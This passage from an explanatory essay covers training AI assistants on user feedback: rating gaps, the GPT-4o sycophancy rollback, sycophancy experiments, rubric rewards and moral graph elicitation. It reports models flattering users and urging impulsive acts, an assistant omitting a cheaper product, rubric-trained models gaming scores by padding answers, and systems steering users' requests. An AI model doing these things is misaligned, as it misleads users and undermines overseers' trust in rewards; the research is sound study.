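The setting made a large gap likely. Shoppers had no reviews or second shop to consult, and a single hidden fact largely decided whether a purchase was a good one. Participants also chose from a short list of questions and read answers that the models had written in advance. The result is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail badly when users can't check what the assistant says, but it doesn't show how often that happens with an ordinary assistant. Using a language model for feedback is probably a smaller problem. In a separate check, its preferences matched the majority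 of 30 people in all 10 scenarios tested.

Feedback given in hindsight can be misleading too, because people rarely learn what would have happened otherwise. In one simulation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $950 machine and didn't mention a $770 one with the same feature. The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. Similarly, if the client pays after three weeks, the translator may be pleased with her letter and never learn that a two-line note would have worked in three days.

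### Who decides what counts as a good result

Liang and colleagues could calculate true utility because they had assigned each shopper's requirement, but a developer doesn't have that information. A real shopper might ask for 8K because a friend mentioned it, when she actually wants to read subtitles from across the room. A simulation that checked only the resolution would then reward the assistant for selling her the wrong television.

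Needs research could supply this missing information. Interviews with freelancers might show that a good reminder gets them the money without driving the client away, and a survey could show how many freelancers care about each of these outcomes. The developer would then know which results to simulate or ask about. The shopping study didn't test this combination, so this use of needs research is plausible but unproven.

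A developer that waits for real users to rate their own results needs to know less in advance, because the translator can judge for herself whether things went well. But the developer couldn't tell from a low rating alone whether the client had refused to pay or had paid and left.

### What users approved of in real conversations

Developers of deployed assistants usually see ratings without results, although users sometimes return to a conversation and say what happened. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to search for conversations with the potential to "disempower" a user in one of three ways:

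- giving them false beliefs about reality
- replacing their own moral judgments with the assistant's
- leading them to hand over actions that ought to express their own values

Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software.

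In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types.

When a conversation contained signs that something had actually gone wrong, the ratings depended on what had gone wrong. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, and most of them still held those beliefs. Users who had acted against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some of them had sent a message that the assistant wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers looked for regret as one of the signs, which partly explains the low ratings. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if approval lasts until people discover a bad result.

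These data are observational, and potential for harm isn't the same as harm. A patient who relies on a doctor is in a similar position and usually benefits. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the raters didn't see an alternative reply. Some may like being told what to do.

Training doesn't necessarily pass this tendency on to the assistant. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) to pick the best. This selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it had apparently learned neither to prefer disempowering replies nor to avoid them.

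### The GPT‑4o rollback

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT‑4o shows how approval can mislead a developer even before an assistant reaches most of its users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

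OpenAI had only weak warning signs before the release. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' response and later said this was the wrong call.

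Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI still considers user feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs data did alone, but it does show that a test of whether users like a model can miss a serious fault.

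A few testers who had spent a long time with the model noticed something that didn't show up in the combined ratings. This is some support for qualitative research, but the testers were experienced model designers judging the assistant's manner, not studying what users were trying to achieve. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which is closer to a hindsight rating.

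### Does sycophancy change what people do?

Two experiments from 2026 complicate the picture, because people's approval and their results didn't simply move in opposite directions.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of an assistant from the same model. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

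In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with an AI assistant that had four versions. They rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. They also found the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy. Making the assistant more sycophantic than usual didn't detectably increase approval, and the four versions didn't detectably differ in how often people changed their opinions.

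The second study was closer to the translator's problem. Another 198 people each wrote two complaint emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They asked the assistant for feedback and revised their drafts. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality didn't differ detectably between versions of the assistant.

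A developer that trained on ratings like those in the first study would move away from the objective version, even though it resisted pressure best. The writing study found no evidence that the other versions would make users' emails worse. But a language model graded those emails, and nobody sent them, so we don't know which ones would have got the right headphones delivered. The objective version may also have lost approval because it sounded blunt. Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone separately from disagreement, so a warmer assistant might be able to disagree without losing approval.

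In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was leaning. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and it made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

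Sycophantic advice can still contain useful information. A translator leaning towards a gentle letter might hear five reasons for it and three against, and she might not have considered one of the three. People may also discount an assistant's praise because they have learned to expect it.

The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the benefit, and its effect on the gap between the two groups was too small to distinguish from having no conversation. People also found it slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, so more flattery didn't increase approval. However, many of the tasks had no correct answer, so bringing the groups closer together wasn't necessarily an improvement. The conversations also lasted about three minutes and mostly concerned small sums or hypothetical choices, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who spends weeks asking an assistant whether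 to leave a partner.

The pairwise ratings that developers train on also reward agreement less than one might expect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public sets of human choices and found that the preferred reply was often no more agreeable than the rejected one. In each set, the preferred reply was more agreeable in a larger share of pairs than it was less agreeable, but the gaps were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

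There were important exceptions. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, voters on Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points. Raters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply in the set with the smallest overall difference, which was collected from annotators in five countries to capture diverse values. A developer might therefore reduce sycophancy while keeping pairwise ratings, by changing who rates replies and what it asks of them.

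Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. If research showed that the translator hates confrontation, adding that to her profile might lead the assistant to write a letter too timid to get her paid.

### The inversion problem

Collecting more behavioural data of the same kind doesn't solve this. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that learns its owner's tastes from what she eats. She loves Doritos and finishes whatever is in the house, so she buys only a few small bags. Because she empties them quickly, the pantry orders larger ones. It may predict what she will eat very accurately, but she ends up eating far more than she wants to.

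They call this an *inversion problem*, because the pantry would have to work backwards from what she does to what she wants. They compare it to sonar. A submarine records how long an echo takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because they know how fast sound travels through water. Inferring preferences from behaviour similarly requires a model of how people choose.

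The translator's two replies make the difficulty concrete. If 75% of raters pick reply A, the usual model puts its score 1.1 points above B's. Suppose that score reflects both how useful a reply is and how attractive its length makes it:

difference in score = difference in usefulness + pull of length

If length doesn't affect raters' votes, A is 1.1 points more useful than B, but if A's extra length gives it a 1.5-point advantage regardless of usefulness, A is 0.4 points less useful. In both cases, raters would prefer A 75% of the time. With a million more votes, we could estimate the 1.1-point gap more precisely, but we still wouldn't know how much of it comes from length and how much from usefulness.

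Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook's news feed, which found that the feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race, even after allowing for users' interest in the content. Users told researchers they valued posts from friends of their own race and of other races about equally. The feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions. The same pattern didn't appear in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, where people choose more deliberately.

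The damage can also stay hidden for a long time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform whose developer wants to benefit users but can see only how much they use it. In this model, some changes increase both use and benefit, while others increase use but make people less happy. A series of changes can steadily increase use until people abruptly quit, so a developer who tracks only engagement would think the changes were succeeding until then.

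Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to survey a sample of users about what they want on reflection and use their answers to reinterpret the clicks of similar users. Developers can also compare quick reactions with more deliberate ones, such as reading an article to the end. Neither correction has to be perfect to help. Search engines improved once engineers allowed for people's tendency to click on whatever appears first, even though many other things influence clicks.

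Research on users' needs could contribute to such a model. Observers might find that some people, like the translator who cut down reply A, want a long draft only as raw material. Conjoint analysis could estimate how strongly length affects people's choices, but only results could show whether the longer letters worked better.

People also differ in what they want, so a single correction won't suit everyone. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) point out that following people's choices repeats their mistakes, while steering everyone towards one option ignores their differences. They suggest that AI could instead help each person think through what they want.

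### When results are a poor guide

The evidence against immediate approval doesn't support any particular alternative. None of these researchers compared ratings with findings from jobs-to-be-done interviews, a conjoint study or fieldwork. A developer persuaded by the shopping experiment could start collecting hindsight ratings without doing any needs research.

Some requests have no later result to measure. Someone who asks for a limerick or chats with a fictional character mostly wants to enjoy it, and an immediate rating measures that fairly directly. Hindsight can still matter if the person later regrets the hours they spent, but it would make no sense to train a model to write limericks using its readers' long-term outcomes.

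When results do matter, they can take a long time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that a hindsight rating gets closer to the ideal the longer the rater waits, assuming that people value later benefits less than earlier ones. The translator might learn within two weeks whether the client paid, but it could take a year to learn whether he remained a client. By then the developer may have replaced the model that wrote the letter.

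Results are also noisy. Suppose one style of reminder gets 60% of clients to pay within two weeks and another gets 65%. A developer would need results from about 2,900 reminders to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. About 30 votes would be enough to detect that raters prefer one letter by three to one.

Results are also hard to attribute to the assistant. The client may have paid because one of his own customers had just paid him, or because the translator phoned after sending the letter. A developer could average out such differences by assigning the two styles at random. That would show which style led to more payments, but not which sentence made the difference or how much the freelancers' own edits had helped.

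The developer would still have to decide which results to count. A letter threatening legal action might bring in the money fastest but end the working relationship. If the developer recorded only payments made within two weeks, training would favour letters like this.

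## Turning a statement of needs into a training target

A developer could avoid rewarding threats by recording that the translator wants to keep her client as well as get paid. But training needs a number for each reply, so someone has to turn that statement into a score. The developer could do this with a rubric based on interviews or fieldwork instead of its own idea of a good answer.

### From a need to a score

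Seven steps lead from what the translator said to a tested change in the assistant, and something drops out at each one:

| Step | In the translator's case | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| State the need | "Able to press for payment without damaging a working relationship" | Other needs, such as noticing late payments sooner |
| Write criteria | "States the amount owed and a due date" | Anything a reader can't check in the reply, such as whether the client will come back |
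| Set weights | 4 points out of 10 | Differences between freelancers in how much each criterion matters |
| Write a rubric or principle | A list of four criteria | Qualities that nobody thought to list |
| Have a judge apply it | A model marks each criterion as met or not met | Circumstances she didn't mention, and how well the reply meets each criterion |
| Calculate the reward | 0.8 for reply B | Which criteria the reply met |
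| Check later results | A hindsight rating after the client responds | What a different letter would have achieved |

Instead of a rubric, the developer could write a principle, such as "help users get paid without straining relationships they want to keep". A principle covers situations that nobody foresaw, but the judge has to decide what it means each time.

Suppose one researcher states the need as in the table. A second researcher, who heard the same interview, writes "able to ask for money without the client taking offence" and therefore puts more weight on warmth. They use the same four criteria, with these invented weights:

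| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | Weight, first wording | Weight, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the amount owed and a due date | No | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| Contains no threat or accusation | Yes | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Thanks the client or mentions their work together | Yes | No | 2 | 4 |
| Asks whether she wants to keep the client, or states an assumption about it | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |

A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all four. Under the first wording, B scores 0.8 and A scores 0.5. Under the second, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.6. Suppose the developer starts from a model that is equally likely to write either reply and sets β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model, to 0.1. Training on the first wording would make B about 20 times as likely as A, while training on the second would make A nearly three times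 as likely as B. Both researchers listened carefully, so the developer can't tell from the interview alone which reply to reward.

The developer could take the weights from the part-worths in a conjoint study, but part-worths measure what freelancers prefer, which may not be what gets them paid.

Adding up points can also give very different letters the same score. Under the first wording, a threatening letter that stated the amount and date and came with a question about the client would score 0.5, the same as letter A. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole pattern of passes and failures as evidence of quality instead of adding up points. Its method scored 1.7 points higher than standard training across four sets of tasks, a small gain. Because a threat is so serious, a developer could simply give a score of zero to any letter that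 contains one.

### Who writes the criteria

Language models often write the criteria, because experts are expensive. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that having doctors write medical rubrics is prohibitively expensive. It also says that earlier research mostly assumed a rubric was available and studied how to train on it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, guided by a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. A small model then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. Adding up the weights worked less well overall than showing GPT-4o-mini the whole rubric and asking for a single score out of ten.

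They tested several versions on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test in which a language model marks answers against rubrics that doctors wrote:

| How the judge scored answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A mark out of ten, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| A mark based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
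| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model with a good answer to work from wrote rubrics about as useful as the doctors' own. Without one, its rubrics worked barely better than comparing each response with a reference answer. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which gives models trained on rubrics an advantage. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't have this problem, the best version of rubric training beat training on marks given without a rubric by up to 7% in relative terms.

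A single generic list of criteria for every question did worse than criteria written for each question, because it missed what each one required. This is a problem for needs research, which usually produces general statements. For example, "able to press for payment without damaging a working relationship" would have to become different criteria for a first payment reminder than for a fourth.

None of these criteria came from asking users about their goals. Doctors know what a safe answer should contain, but may not know what the patient plans to do with it. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), which trains models to build web applications, comes somewhat closer to users' goals. People with relevant knowledge, helped by a language model, list requirements that a user would notice, such as a panel opening after a click, and let the model being trained choose how to meet them.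 But a requirement like this still doesn't describe the user's underlying goal.

### How models exploit a rubric

Training on a rubric can raise the score without improving the answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes, mistakes by the judge and gaps in the rubric. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger one. Three even stronger models then marked the same answers against the same criteria.

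In the medical run with the weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Suppose reply A names the amount owed but gives no due date. A judge that made this mistake would raise A's score under the first wording from 0.5 to 0.9, putting it ahead of B. Splitting the criterion in two would reduce the mistake's effect on the score.

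A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, so the model could gain points by adding material.

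The evidence on the cause is only correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version once. They also relied on models to compare the answers, although they checked those models against human experts on individual criteria. Even so, this could plausibly happen to the translator. Three of her four criteria require something to be present, so a letter could earn full marks and still be too long for her client to read.

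Training on criteria doesn't always make answers longer. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-curated criteria raised the number of perfect scores on 81 test prompts from 21 to 30 and shortened the average answer by a third. The biggest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and the answers still failed some factual criteria.

Researchers have proposed several defences:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list.
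- *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer help to distinguish between answers. Both of the translator's replies avoid threats, for example. But removing that criterion could let threats creep back in.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.
- *MetaRubric* (2026) checks whether the judge still gives credit after the required evidence has been removed from an answer.

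A developer could also use Chen and colleagues' method to describe what the finished reward encourages, then compare that description with the original need. These checks can show whether a model is meeting its rubric honestly, but not whether meeting the rubric leads to anyone getting paid.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues designed their interviews to produce a training target. They recruited 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and politics. Each person chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and the weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed each person about what the answer should take into account.

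The interviewer looked for *values*, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value. If a participant answered with a slogan, the interviewer asked about a time they had acted on it, or about someone they admired, and what that person had paid attention to.

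GPT-4 turned the answers into a *values card* with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT should look for signs of genuine curiosity and for chances to guide users towards their passions. A card is more specific than a word like "honesty", which one person might take to mean admitting doubt and another might take to mean choosing words carefully.

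The next step was to decide which values should guide an answer. A language model labelled each question with *contexts*, such as advising someone in distress. GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. A value counts as wiser than another if it clarifies what really mattered about the other value or balances that value with something else that matters. In the context of motivating a child, for instance, participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline.

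When most participants agreed, the researchers added an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for each context, they used PageRank, a method developed to rank web pages. If people judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then the arrow from A to B also adds to C's score.

Nearly everyone (97%) ended up with a card, and 89% felt that the process represented them well. Also, 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph, even if others had judged another value wiser. The arrows in the graph formed only one small loop, so people's judgments were largely consistent.

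The other results are less convincing. Women who had considered an abortion expressed one value more often than any other, and that value rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds expertise, but the evidence is one value from about 13 conversations. Participants also approved cards from the other two questions as often as cards from their own (both 38%). This could mean the values apply widely, or that they are too broad to distinguish one situation from another.

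GPT-4 also had a lot of influence, because it conducted the interviews, drafted the cards and wrote persuasive stories about becoming wiser. In one transcript, a participant accepted a card about following religious beliefs, but only for fellow Christians. GPT-4 had told her that the card would guide ChatGPT's conversations with her specifically. But according to the project's first report, *OpenAI x DFT*, the aim was a single model for people of all political groups and cultures.

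Klingefjord and colleagues didn't train a model on the graph. They suggest that a model could identify the context of a conversation, look up the wisest value for it, and have a person or another model rate how well each response follows that value. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* later sought funding for a trained model, a dataset and a paper, but the project's final report gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024, is a small model trained on synthetic conversations that use similar lists of things to attend to. Its documentation doesn't mention the 500 participants' graph and reports no test of whether the model's answers are better. It is therefore still unknown whether a moral graph would improve an assistant.

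The method also suits the abortion question better than the unpaid invoice. The translator wants a due date in her letter because it helps her get paid, so an interviewer looking only for things people value for their own sake would leave the date out. The interview might produce a good card about treating clients with respect, but the developer would still need other research to find out what makes a reminder work.

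### Public input on written principles

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) asked roughly 1,000 Americans to submit rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's. Anthropic favoured statements with broad support across groups with different opinions, then trained a model on the resulting principles. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such principles can be too vague to guide behaviour, citing statements such as "The AI should be fun." They also ran two similar exercises with 300 people each and report that participants rated the moral graph process higher on every relevant question. However, they designed that process themselves, and the ratings measure how people felt about taking part, not how the trained models behave.

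In 2025 OpenAI used public input to check its existing principles, the *Model Spec*. It asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge responses to contentious prompts, compared their judgments with the document, and revised some passages. Asking people to react to actual responses avoids some vagueness, but it reveals less about their reasons than an interview would.

Several of the moral graph's creators later contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment*, which criticises both preference rankings and written principles. It recommends more structured models of what people value, but acknowledges that these are still mostly theoretical and that few people have built one.

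### Whose goal counts

An assistant can serve users with different needs if it knows which of them it is talking to. When it doesn't, somebody has to choose a default. Suppose 75 freelancers each gain 0.1 points from a gentle letter and the other 25 each lose 1 point because they lose a client over it. Most of the group would vote for the gentle letter, but it leaves the group as a whole 17.5 points worse off. Dai and Fleisig suggest checking for this kind of loss, which voting theorists call *distortion*. But someone still has to decide that losing a client matters ten times as much as sending a slightly nicer letter.

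A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to support adding up people's gains. If everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers any option that everyone prefers, then its goal must be a weighted sum of theirs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people's values may not fit on one scale and that following a majority can seriously harm a minority. They propose that people agree on suitable standards for each kind of system, so a legal assistant and a writing assistant could follow different ones.

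The client has interests too, although a study of freelancers wouldn't interview him. He may dispute the invoice or be short of money himself. If every freelancer's assistant learns to press harder, he may pay whoever presses hardest, and freelancers as a group will gain little. A rubric could require letters to be truthful and fair to the recipient, but freelancers might not ask for that.

How a developer makes money can also affect which needs it studies. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection can become "daily active users" for a company and revenue for its investors. The translator might be best served by invoicing software that sends reminders for her, but a developer that earns money from her conversations has reason to study her letter-writing instead. Publishing the needs, criteria and weights would let outsiders see such choices. In *Assessing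 the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) addresses a related worry that powerful parties could use personal AI advisers to manipulate people. He argues that his proposed design would prevent outside interference if developers honoured it, but this does not settle what would make them honour it.

### Overriding what the user asked for

Suppose research shows that short reminders get invoices paid sooner, but the translator asks the assistant for a long, warm one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give reasons not to treat her request as final. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, vary with context and change as people learn. People also adapt to bad circumstances, so a freelancer whose clients always pay late may stop wanting anything better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that an assistant should meet the standards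 of a good assistant rather than just satisfy preferences, and that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. They think ratings already work partly this way, because annotators usually judge how helpful a reply is instead of saying what they want themselves.

But they also say that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best. On this view, a finding about freelancers in general isn't enough to overrule a translator who, unlike the researcher, has met the client.

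An assistant could instead follow what the translator would want if she were better informed. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, points out that somebody has to decide what counts as full information, and preferences alone can't settle that. A researcher who says the translator "really" wants a short letter is making such a decision for her.

The assistant could also change what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system rewarded across many conversations could learn to steer people towards requests that are easier to satisfy. They suggest designing it to have no preference between the tasks it might be given. One objection is that a system able to commit to a plan in advance could still favour some tasks over others.

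Overriding a request is easiest to defend when the user can see the change and reverse it. The assistant could write the long letter the user asked for, mention that shorter ones tend to bring payment sooner, and offer to cut it. Shortening it without telling the user would be much harder to justify, even if the research were right.

### Asking the user

The assistant could also ask the translator what she wants, which would give it up-to-date information about her own case. Whether that is worth her time depends on how often the answer would change the letter. Suppose the right kind of letter is worth 1 to a freelancer, the wrong kind is worth 0.4, and answering a question costs 0.05. If 80% of freelancers want to keep the client, always writing a gentle letter is worth 0.88 on average:

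0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88

Asking first is worth 0.95, so the assistant should ask. But if 95% of freelancers want to keep the client, writing the gentle letter straight away is worth 0.97, so the assistant should write it without asking. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile when more than about 8% of freelancers want the other kind of letter. Interviews could identify the question to ask, and a survey could estimate that percentage.

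Training an assistant to ask well takes more than rewarding questions. The fourth criterion in the translator's rubric gives credit for asking about the client, so a model could earn the point by asking even when she has already provided that information. A better criterion would be "fits what the user has said about the client, and asks or states an assumption only if she hasn't said". A short draft with a stated assumption would meet this criterion without making her wait.

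Questions are most useful for things the translator knows, such as whether she wants to keep the client. She is less likely to know whether the client would respond better to a short letter or a warm one, and asking which she prefers would produce another preference signal.
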